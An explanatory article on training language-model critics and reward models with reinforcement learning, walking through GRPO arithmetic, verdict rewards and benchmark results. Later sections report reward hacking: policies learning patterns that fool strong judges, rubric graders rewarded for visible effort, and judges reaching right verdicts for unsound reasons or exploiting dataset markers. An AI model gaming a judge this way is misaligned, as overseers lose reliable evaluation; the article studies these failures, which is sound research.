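# Training language models to critique with reinforcement learning, and whether the skill carries over to multi-turn tasks

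## Reward models, critics and reinforcement learning

Critique training methods teach a language model to judge outputs. The model reads a question and an answer, writes what is right or wrong with the answer, and usually closes with a verdict such as "correct" or "response A is better". Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly taught this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many critiques and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most experiments concern one finished answer to one prompt, such as a chat reply, a program or a solution to a mathematics problem. Language models now also work as agents, taking many actions in a row on a website or in a code repository, but far less work has gone into critics for that setting.

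### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action, in the simplest setup, is the entire reply. A reward is a numerical grade for the action, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward over many prompts. A critic under training also produces text for reward, so it is technically a policy too. In discussions of critics, it is clearer to use "policy" only for the model that answers or acts, and "critic" for the model that judges it.

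For a chat reply, no formula supplies the reward. Developers instead show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, so that its numbers agree with the choices people made. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single score. They assume that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

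P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley–Terry model of preference, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair in the data. If the reward model scores the preferred reply 2 and the other 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so the update is larger. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

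Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a policy in training moves steadily away from the kind of text used to fit the reward model, so the reward model's scores become extrapolations. The policy can then gain reward without getting better, which is why developers add the penalty.

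A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It produces reasoning or a critique, then ends with a score or preference that a program can extract. The simplest version uses an existing model with no special training, prompted to compare two replies, explain briefly and finish with a letter for the winner. Other versions grade one reply at a time.

Whether writing a critique improves a reward model's judgement depends on the comparison. The RLHF textbook reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones on reward-model benchmarks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed direct comparisons and found that generative reward models typically do better in some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. That control makes the second finding more informative for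 reasoning tasks. Generative reward models are also slower, because a page of critique takes much longer to produce than one number.

### Two meanings of "critic"

Long before language models wrote critiques, reinforcement learning researchers used "critic" to mean a value function, a model that outputs a number estimating future reward. A language critic is a language model that writes critiques. Papers on both kinds now appear, often with only "critic" in the title.

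Suppose a policy must write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its program sets a running maximum to zero, then goes through the list and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a larger number. This works on most lists but returns zero if every number is negative. A value function given this program might output 0.2, an estimated one-in-five chance of passing the hidden tests, which the training algorithm can compare with the actual result. A language critic might write: "The running maximum starts at zero, so a list of negative numbers returns zero. Start from the first element instead. Verdict: incorrect." The policy can use this critique to fix the program.

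A value function can also score half a program, but its estimate depends on which policy will write the rest, whereas the correctness of a finished answer does not depend on who wrote it. A strong policy may repair a bad first line, while a weak one carries on from it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the policy's size and the share of problems it has been solving (29% in the paper's example) in the value model's prompt. The prompt then asks for the chance that the policy will finish a partial solution correctly, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The paper reports that even GPT-5, a strong general model, estimated these chances poorly when it was given too little information about the policy.

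A critic's output format does not determine which kind of critic it is. Shan and colleagues' value model reasons in text before giving a number, but it still estimates future reward. The language critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) serves much of the purpose of a value function by predicting in words how the rest of an attempt will go and then explaining whether the latest action was good.

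### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of this check as the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This avoids the cost and noise of human ratings, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it requires problems with accessible answers, and a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which step went wrong.

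No script can decide whether a critique is good, so researchers check a proxy. They can compare the critic's verdict with a known label, or give the critique to the policy and test the revised answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the second method to programs.

Much of this work relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. A raw reward is hard to interpret because passing a hard problem means more than passing an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, gets its baseline from a value function. *DeepSeekMath* objects that the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate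 at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and takes the group's average as the baseline. The advantage of output i, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. As in PPO, a clipping rule stops any one update from changing the probabilities too much. A critic trained with GRPO thus needs no critic in the older sense.

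For example, a language critic might write four critiques of the faulty largest-number program from earlier. The first identifies the starting value of zero as the error, the second criticizes the variable names, the third reports no errors, and the fourth wrongly identifies the loop as the error. The policy revises the program once for each critique. Only the revision after the first critique passes the tests, so the critiques receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

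- The mean is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are 0.75 for the first critique and −0.25 for each of the others.
- The average of the squared differences is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
- Dividing gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the useful critique and about −0.58 for each of the other three.

The algorithm applies the +1.73 to every word of the first critique. If that critique also contained a false remark about speed, that remark becomes more likely too, because the reward measured only what happened to the program.

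If all four revisions had failed, or all four had passed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. With k successes in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.433 for one success in four, 0.5 for two and zero for none or four.

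Such unanimous groups are common. If each output succeeds with probability p, a group of G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. If a critic's critiques lead to a correct revision one time in twenty, 81% of groups of four are unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Larger groups are unanimous less often but take more compute. In practice, critic training therefore concentrates on problems where the quality of the critique makes a difference, as Xie and colleagues also conclude. The critic learns nothing from programs that the policy will repair regardless of the critique, or from programs that the policy cannot repair with any advice.

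### Single-turn tasks, multi-turn tasks and revision rounds

In a single-turn task, the policy gives one answer to one prompt, and a person or program grades that answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a one-step decision problem in which the goal is to maximise the expected value of a single reward, E[r(a)]. According to *RAGEN* (2025), earlier reinforcement learning for language models often assumed this setting.

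In a multi-turn task the policy acts repeatedly in an environment, and each action affects what it sees next. An agent booking a flight reads a page, clicks a link and reads the page that opens. It sees only part of the situation (the page, not the airline's database), and the same click may not always have the same result. The goal is now to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole attempt, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The full record of observations and actions is called a trajectory. *Turn-PPO* (2025) notes that a single-turn task is formally the case with one turn.

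A revision round is one cycle of critique and new attempt, and researchers can run several rounds on the same answer. Transcripts of revision rounds and of turns with a website look much alike, since both show messages going back and forth, and some papers use one word for both. Xie and colleagues, for instance, write of "multi-turn revisions" when their critic and policy rework one program several times.

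The underlying tasks differ in whether a mistake disappears with the next attempt or stays in the environment. Five rounds on the largest-number function still end in one program, graded by the same tests, and the bad drafts only use some computing time. An agent that has paid for the wrong flight cannot discard the purchase in the same way. Hong and colleagues point out that self-correction methods in general depend on being able to undo earlier actions; their own experiments give the agent one chance at each task. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a critique depends on the draft before it and a series of revision rounds could be written as a longer episode, but it matters a good deal for judging a critic.

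### From supervised critiques to reinforcement learning

The first large experiments with trained critics used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on critiques written by people, mostly of summaries that answer a question about a passage. In one example, the summary of a story about a king gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it should mention the video game Minecraft, where the story turns out to take place. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques, and larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. The models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to state the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign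 of this gap closing as models grew. Imitation also rewards resemblance to a human critique whether or not the critique helps anyone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critics of code with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring model errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. From 2025 on, researchers turned to rewards that a program can check, both for critics of code, as in Xie and colleagues' work, and for generative reward models such as *RM-R1* (2025), which writes its own grading criteria before it compares two replies.

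Researchers train models to critique with reinforcement learning to get a better reward model or a better policy. The reward model's judgments can be used to rank answers or as the reward for training a policy. A policy can improve either because a separate critic's feedback helps it make better revisions or because the model trained to critique then answers better itself.

Nearly all of the work described so far uses rewards from single-turn tasks. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring as under-explored for agents, although *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) does reward a model for picking the better of two possible next actions. It is an open question whether a model trained by reinforcement learning to criticise finished answers also becomes better at judging or choosing actions in a multi-turn task, and whether practice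 on actions carries over to criticising finished answers.

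## Training a judge by rewarding correct verdicts

The simplest way to train a critic by reinforcement learning is to reward it whenever its verdict matches a label the developers already have, ignoring the rest of the critique. This method doesn't require anyone to rate the critique or a policy to revise its answer. In 2025 several groups used this verdict reward to train generative reward models for chat, code, mathematics and images, all of which judged finished answers.

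### One step of training

In a typical example from *RM-R1*, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, while answer B explains the disease and describes seven. Suppose B is labeled the better answer. One training step then works as follows.

1. The judge receives the question, both answers and an instruction to reason first and finish with a letter inside fixed tags.
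2. It writes seven separate judgements of the same input. They differ because each word involves some random sampling.
3. A program extracts the letter from each judgement and pays +1 for a B and −1 for anything else.
4. GRPO compares each reward with the group. If five of the seven judgements chose B, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90, so each correct judgement has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58.
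5. The update makes the five correct judgements more likely and the other two less likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Some papers use rewards of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. Under GRPO the choice makes no difference. With either pair, if five judgements out of seven are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +0.63 and the wrong ones −1.58. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *J1* that a negative reward for wrong verdicts made their judge marginally worse. Its score fell by 6.3 points on one benchmark but rose by 2.9 on another, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the reward.

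With two candidates, a guess is right half the time. A judge that guesses at random will produce both correct and incorrect verdicts in 98% of groups of seven, and GRPO will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. Most of this noise cancels out over thousands of pairs, but a correct verdict always earns the full reward, even when the reasoning behind it is unsound.

### Where the labels come from

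In chat, a label records a preference, and many developers save money by using a language model's choices instead of people's. Pan and colleagues note that models favour their own text and favour answers because of their position in the prompt. A judge trained on such labels is rewarded for reproducing these biases.

Whitehouse and colleagues got labels for 17,000 real chat prompts without asking people for preferences. They used pairs of answers in which the one labeled worse came from a model that had altered the user's request and then answered the altered version. These labels cost little and are probably right most of the time, but they reward a judge for noticing that an answer has missed the request, which is a narrower skill than telling a good answer from a mediocre one.

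Preference data can also contain accidental clues to the correct verdict. RM-R1 reports that in about 30% of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used collection, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker. RM-R1 removed that part of the data and added 18,000 pairs on code and mathematics, for a total of about 72,000 pairs.

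In mathematics, the label can come from a known answer. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) samples many solutions to a problem, marks each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trains the judge to reproduce the mark without seeing the known answer. Final answers are easy to match for the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers. Matching is harder for MATH, a collection of competition problems, because an answer can be a formula with many equivalent forms, so Zhou and colleagues also relied on language models and human annotators for their test problems from MATH. Even with perfect matching, the labels contain some noise, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps.

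Developers can run tests on code, but tests miss any bug they do not trigger. For RM-R1's 8,000 code pairs, a model instead plants a bug in a piece of code, and the damaged version becomes the worse answer. These labels should be fairly reliable, but the planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

### Rubrics and worked solutions before the verdict

RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and compares the two answers against it. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its own solution.

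On the sickle-cell question, the trained judge gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose B, because A listed symptoms that its critique called untypical, such as vision loss. A version trained without RM-R1's first stage had no criterion for accuracy and chose A for its clear, wide-ranging list. The developers present the comparison as evidence of better judgement. But the first critique is wrong about vision loss, which is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease because the disease can damage the retina.

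RM-R1's first stage is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate text from a stronger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for about 8,700 pairs, and roughly a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. The developers gave OpenAI's o3 each wrong judgement and the correct verdict, and asked it to write a corrected version. After learning from this set, the judge was trained with reinforcement learning on the other 64,000 pairs. The developers also trained judges from models that had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples by DeepSeek-R1. These judges skipped the distillation stage.

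RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being biased by style. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios. The scores below are percentages of correct choices. A scalar judge is an ordinary reward model that outputs only a number.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
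| RM-R1 32B, from a DeepSeek-R1-distilled model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from an ordinary chat model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM 70B, scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an ordinary chat model | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

Most of the lead comes from RM-Bench, where the best RM-R1 judge reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with previous records of about 73% and 63%. The scalar models still score higher on RewardBench. At around 7 or 8 billion parameters, a scalar model is also better on average, so writing a rubric or a solution seems to help only when the judge is strong enough to get it right. The models in the table were trained on different data, so the comparison is limited evidence about the method.

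The ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of the method at a time, give cleaner evidence. On RewardBench, the untrained 32B model averaged 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding rubrics raised it to 90.1%, also sorting tasks into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8%, and distillation beforehand raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for two thirds of the total gain, although *RM-R1* concludes that it is insufficient. It also lowered the score on easy chat from 95.8% to 92.5%, and distillation recovered most of that loss. The chat category has only 358 pairs, so a three-point change is about eleven pairs.

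To test whether reasoning helps with the data held fixed, the developers also fine-tuned the same 32B model on all the pairs to output only the correct letter. This model averaged 77.4% across the three benchmarks. Distillation alone, on an eighth of the data, gave 79.2%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to 81.2%. Nearly two thirds of the gap between 77.4% and 81.2% comes from RMB.

### Combining several judgements

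Developers can have a generative reward model judge the same answers several times and pool the results, whereas a scalar model would give the same number each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed DeepSeek-GRM for this kind of repeated judging in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The judge first writes principles for the question, much like RM-R1's rubrics, then critiques the answers and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The verdict reward is +1 if the answer with the best label gets the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, its score must equal the label to earn the +1.

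The idea for the principles came from a small test. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles before judging, its accuracy on hard chat questions went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had previously led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, the weaker model on which they built the judge, rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. Since good principles improve accuracy, reinforcement learning can be used to train a model to write more of them.

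Liu and colleagues pool judgements by shuffling the answers, sampling the judge again and adding up the scores. Two answers that both get a 7 in one judgement may total 58 and 54 after eight. The team also trained a small model, which they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement is correct, so that they could discard the half it rated least likely to be correct before adding up the scores.

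DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% over four benchmark scores with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with thirty-two. Adding the meta reward model raised the score with thirty-two to 72.8%. The same base model without DeepSeek-GRM's training gained only 0.6 points from sampling eight judgements instead of one. An intermediate version, trained on filtered judgements but without reinforcement learning, scored 67.8% with one judgement and 69.3% with eight. Reinforcement learning therefore added 0.1 points with one judgement and 1.3 points with eight.

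A scalar model trained on compatible data did worse than DeepSeek-GRM overall but better on tasks with checkable answers, scoring 66.7% against 59.8%. Even with 32 judgements and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2% on those tasks. The researchers also noticed that when they showed the judge the right answer in advance, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. RM-R1's corrected judgements carry the same risk, because o3 was given the verdict before it wrote the reasons.

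### When the answers swap places

A judge that compares two answers may change its verdict when their order is swapped. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs from mathematics, science, code and instruction following, an untrained 8B Llama model changed its verdict in 44% of cases, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

Whitehouse and colleagues show each pair of answers to the judge in both orders within the same training batch. In one version of J1, they reward the judge only if both verdicts are correct. In another, the judge sees and scores one answer at a time, so order cannot matter. Their labels only say which answer in a pair is better, so they score the two answers separately and reward the judge if the better one scores higher. This judge can give both answers the same score, which leaves the pair undecided.

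| 8B judge on PPE Correctness | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes, or tied scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compares two answers | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained on both orders, reward only if both verdicts are correct | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Trained to score one answer at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Much of the scoring judge's ten-point lead comes from how the benchmark counts verdicts. A judge gets no credit if its verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped, even though one of its two verdicts was correct. The best comparing judge is right 58.3% of the time when the two orders are averaged, and the scoring judge is right 58.5% of the time if its ties are broken at random. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 72.6% for the comparing judge and 71.9% for the scoring judge. Scoring answers separately makes the verdicts more consistent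 without making the judge much better at telling good answers from bad ones. Consistency is still useful, because a judge whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers cannot produce a stable ranking.

J1 also allows a fair comparison between reinforcement learning and an older method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse outputs. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained with DPO on the same 22,000 pairs and started from the same kind of Llama model as J1. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% on PPE overall and EvalPlanner scored 67.9%. At 8 billion, the gap was wider, with 59.8% for J1 and 54.1% for EvalPlanner. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general reasoning model with no special training as a judge, beat the 70B J1 on PPE Correctness, 76.5% to 72.9%.

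### Keeping the training stable

A verdict has only two possible values, and once the judge is right most of the time, nearly every reward in a batch is the same. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, ran into this problem when they trained a 7B judge of answers to questions about images. They started from Reinforce++, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of over one group. In a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong verdict gets an advantage of about −16 and can dominate the update.

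The problem is worse with more outputs, because a single failure among N outputs has an advantage of −√(N − 1). This is −16 for 256 outputs but only −2.4 for the groups of seven that RM-R1 uses. Zhang and colleagues set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero, which prevents the large update but also means that the model learns nothing from the only mistake in a large batch.

Zhang and colleagues found another source of instability in the clipping rule, which uses the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one. The rule does not cap this ratio for words in a bad judgement, where the advantage is negative. If one of those words was very unlikely when the judge wrote it and has since become likely, the ratio can reach the tens of thousands. Zhang and colleagues cap it at 1,000 before computing the loss. Without their changes, training collapsed at around step 150. Training RM-R1 without distillation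 led to a milder form of the same problem, a sharp fall in reward late in training.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, where GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the label or failed three times. This avoids groups in which every verdict is correct. It probably also raises the share of wrong labels, since a strong model will keep disagreeing with a mistaken label.

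The finished judge scored 71.9% on VL Reward-Bench, compared with 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Taking the majority of fifteen judgements raised the judge's score to 76.5%. The researchers see a sign of untapped potential in the fact that at least one of fifteen judgements was correct in nearly every case, although random guessing between two options would achieve this 99.997% of the time.

### Judging a single solution

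Choosing the better of two solutions is little help if both are wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge, Libra-RM, to read one mathematical solution and decide whether it is correct. Its reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for overly long judgements. For testing, they built Libra Bench from 204 hard problems and 3,740 solutions, half of them correct, written by five reasoning models. They removed the models' private reasoning from the solutions.

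Scalar reward models did poorly on it. The best reached 66.6%, and a Skywork model that scores about 94% on RewardBench reached 55.1%, barely above chance. GPT-4.1 scored 69.1%, DeepSeek-R1 78.8% and the mathematics version of Libra-RM 81.7%. A pretrained model trained directly with reinforcement learning, without examples from a stronger model, scored 68.9%.

Wrong solutions are harder to judge than correct ones. Libra-RM rejected 11% of the correct solutions but accepted 25% of the wrong ones, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 33% of the wrong ones. If a policy solves half of its problems and Libra-RM's error rates stay the same, 78% of the solutions the judge accepts are correct. If the policy solves only 30%, the figure drops to 60%. The judge is therefore least reliable as a source of reward on hard problems, where a policy has the most to learn.

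### Choosing answers and training policies

The use of a judge that takes the least compute is best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the judge picks one. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues includes a comparison in which Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote sixteen solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The final answers were correct on 91.0% of problems when a scalar reward model picked the solution, and on 93.4% when a generative reward model built on the same base model did.

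Picking the best reply from a longer list is harder than choosing between two. On the helpfulness part of RMB, the 32B version of RM-R1 chose the better of two replies 79% of the time but succeeded in 64% of the best-of-N tests. GPT-4o scored about the same on both. A judge that compares pairs also needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair among sixteen answers, while a judge that scores each answer separately needs sixteen judgements.

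Training a policy takes far more judgements, and each can run to thousands of words. The RM-R1 paper suggests letting the judge work on one batch while the policy writes the next, so that training speed depends on the slower of the two. But its main experiments test the judge only on benchmarks, as do those for J1 and R1-Reward, and the DeepSeek-GRM paper leaves using the judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

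Zhou and colleagues had seven judges of differing accuracy each label four solutions per problem without seeing the known answers, then used DPO to train two small reasoning models on the resulting pairs. The more accurate a judge was on Libra Bench, the better the models trained on its labels tended to do on the AIME. With Libra-RM as the judge, a 7B Qwen model rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 competition and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 one. An 8B Llama model rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 competition.

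This is the most direct evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness, but it comes from favourable conditions. Many of the solutions in Libra Bench are for the same AIME problems that the researchers later used to test the policies. Each competition year has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. The policies also learned from a fixed set of pairs, so they could not search for answers that would fool the judge.

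A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has a chance to find its judge's weaknesses, because it keeps producing new answers and keeps the habits that score well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on tasks without checkable answers. When graded by a trusted "gold-standard" judge, policies trained by reasoning judges did significantly better than those trained by judges that did not reason. This advantage depended on high reasoning effort and on training the judge on the gold-standard judge's reasoning. With enough training, though, even a policy as weak as Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. High marks from a strong judge are therefore weak evidence that such a policy has improved, and a benchmark of answers written before training began cannot reveal the problem.

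*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one way scores can rise without better answers. A language model grading solutions against a checklist gives credit for visible effort such as self-correction and re-checking, and a policy can add more of both while its answer stays the same. The paper's method gives each step of a solution its own reward and applies that reward only to the words of that step. It needs a checklist for every problem, and no public dataset pairs checklists with reasoning data at the scale reinforcement learning requires.

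## Whether a critique supports its verdict

A reader may want a critique to reach the right verdict, give true reasons, and have reached the verdict because of those reasons. A verdict reward depends only on the verdict, and a critique can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose several critics all correctly answer "incorrect" for the faulty largest-number program, which returns zero for a list of negative numbers.

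- A careful critic tries a list of negative numbers, sees that the program would return zero, and says so. Its verdict is right, its reason is true, and the reason produced the verdict.
- A careless critic says that the loop skips the last element. The loop does no such thing, so the verdict is right and the reason is false.
- A prejudiced critic has learned that programs with one-letter variable names usually fail. It rejects the program because of the names, then looks for a fault and finds the starting value. Its verdict is right and its reason is true, but the reason played no part in the decision. If a correct program had the same kind of names, this critic would reject that too and would have to invent a fault.

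The verdict can be checked against a label, and anyone who can read the program can check the stated reason. But a careful critic and a prejudiced one may write exactly the same words, so readers can't tell from the text what produced the verdict. Finding out requires an experiment, such as the test with injected rationales in *Agentic Critical Training*.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of two models reaching the same verdict for very different reasons. A user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, each under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose answer B, as a human expert had. o3 pointed out that answer A broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which said the adverts were under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. o3 found three of the four points the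 expert had listed and o3-mini found none, yet a reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both.

### What guessing does to training

A judge model that can identify the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and picks at random in the other 40, will be right on 20 of those 40 on average. It then scores about 80%, and about a quarter of the verdicts it is rewarded for are random guesses.

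*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where there are many possible answers and a guess is rarely right. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a solver that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest gets fewer than one in a thousand of its rewards by luck. Developers often remove true-or-false questions from mathematics training data because they are easy to guess, but they can't avoid two-way choices when training a judge to choose between two replies.

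Under GRPO, the guesses matter more than their share of the rewards suggests. The judge learns nothing from the 60 pairs it knows, because every verdict in each group is right, so the whole update comes from the 40 pairs where it guesses. (Real judges also half-know some answers, so the split is less sharp.) The noise from these guesses mostly cancels out over many pairs, unless a shortcut works slightly better than chance. Suppose the longer answer is better in 24 of the 40 hard pairs. A judge that learns to pick the longer answer in those pairs will score 84%, and the share of its rewarded verdicts without a proper basis will rise from 25% to 29%.

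*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 14B judge trained with a verdict reward. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written explanations, the judge's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, so the judge was right for sound reasons less often after training. The effect was weaker in an 8B judge, whose reasons got slightly better on HelpSteer3 and slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

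Wang, Liu and colleagues found that after training with a verdict reward, the judge praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of the reasons in its critiques, up from 18%. They suspect that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it.

### Rewarding reasons that match people's

To reward good reasons, developers need a way to recognise them. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand and tried several automatic graders. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was sound, it agreed with the labels on 24 of the 49. It agreed on 42 when it extracted the main arguments from the critique and from a human annotator's explanation, ignoring nitpicks, and measured how much the two sets of arguments overlapped.

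The overlap score, F1, combines the share of the model's arguments that the annotator also made with the share of the annotator's arguments that the model found. A critique passes if its score is above 0.5. This is fairly strict, because if the model and the annotator each make two arguments and share one, the score is exactly 0.5 and the critique fails.

By this measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with poor reasons, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1. Some of these reasons were true but trivial, or just different from the annotator's, so the share of correct verdicts with false reasons is probably lower.

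The team's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with poor reasons and 1 + λ for a right verdict with good reasons, where λ is at most 1. The judge can therefore learn from a group of four right verdicts, which would teach it nothing if only the verdict were rewarded. If two of the four critiques give good reasons, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. The size of λ doesn't affect the advantages in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

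Most preference data has no human explanations, so the team trained another model on HelpSteer3 to predict the reward for pairs without them. They kept updating this predictor during training because its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed. When they gave the bonus only on pairs with human explanations, the judge did worse than with no bonus.

The bonus for good reasons raised a 7B judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques changed more. They contained 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 from a judge trained only on verdicts, and used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The team also trained a policy with each judge and used four language models to compare the policies' replies. On average, the policy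 trained with the judge given the bonus won 52% of the comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace the overlap score with a checklist. A model trained on human explanations lists the points that a good critique of the two answers should cover, and a second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

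where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that matches two of four points and omits the other two scores 0.67. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, the score falls to 0.57, so a false claim costs more than silence. But the formula counts only points on the checklist, so a critic can invent a fault about something else at no cost.

As in the earlier method, the bonus is λ times the score and applies only when the verdict is correct. If every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge receives one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist, but not the correct verdict, and writes a new critique and verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the failed one in the group.

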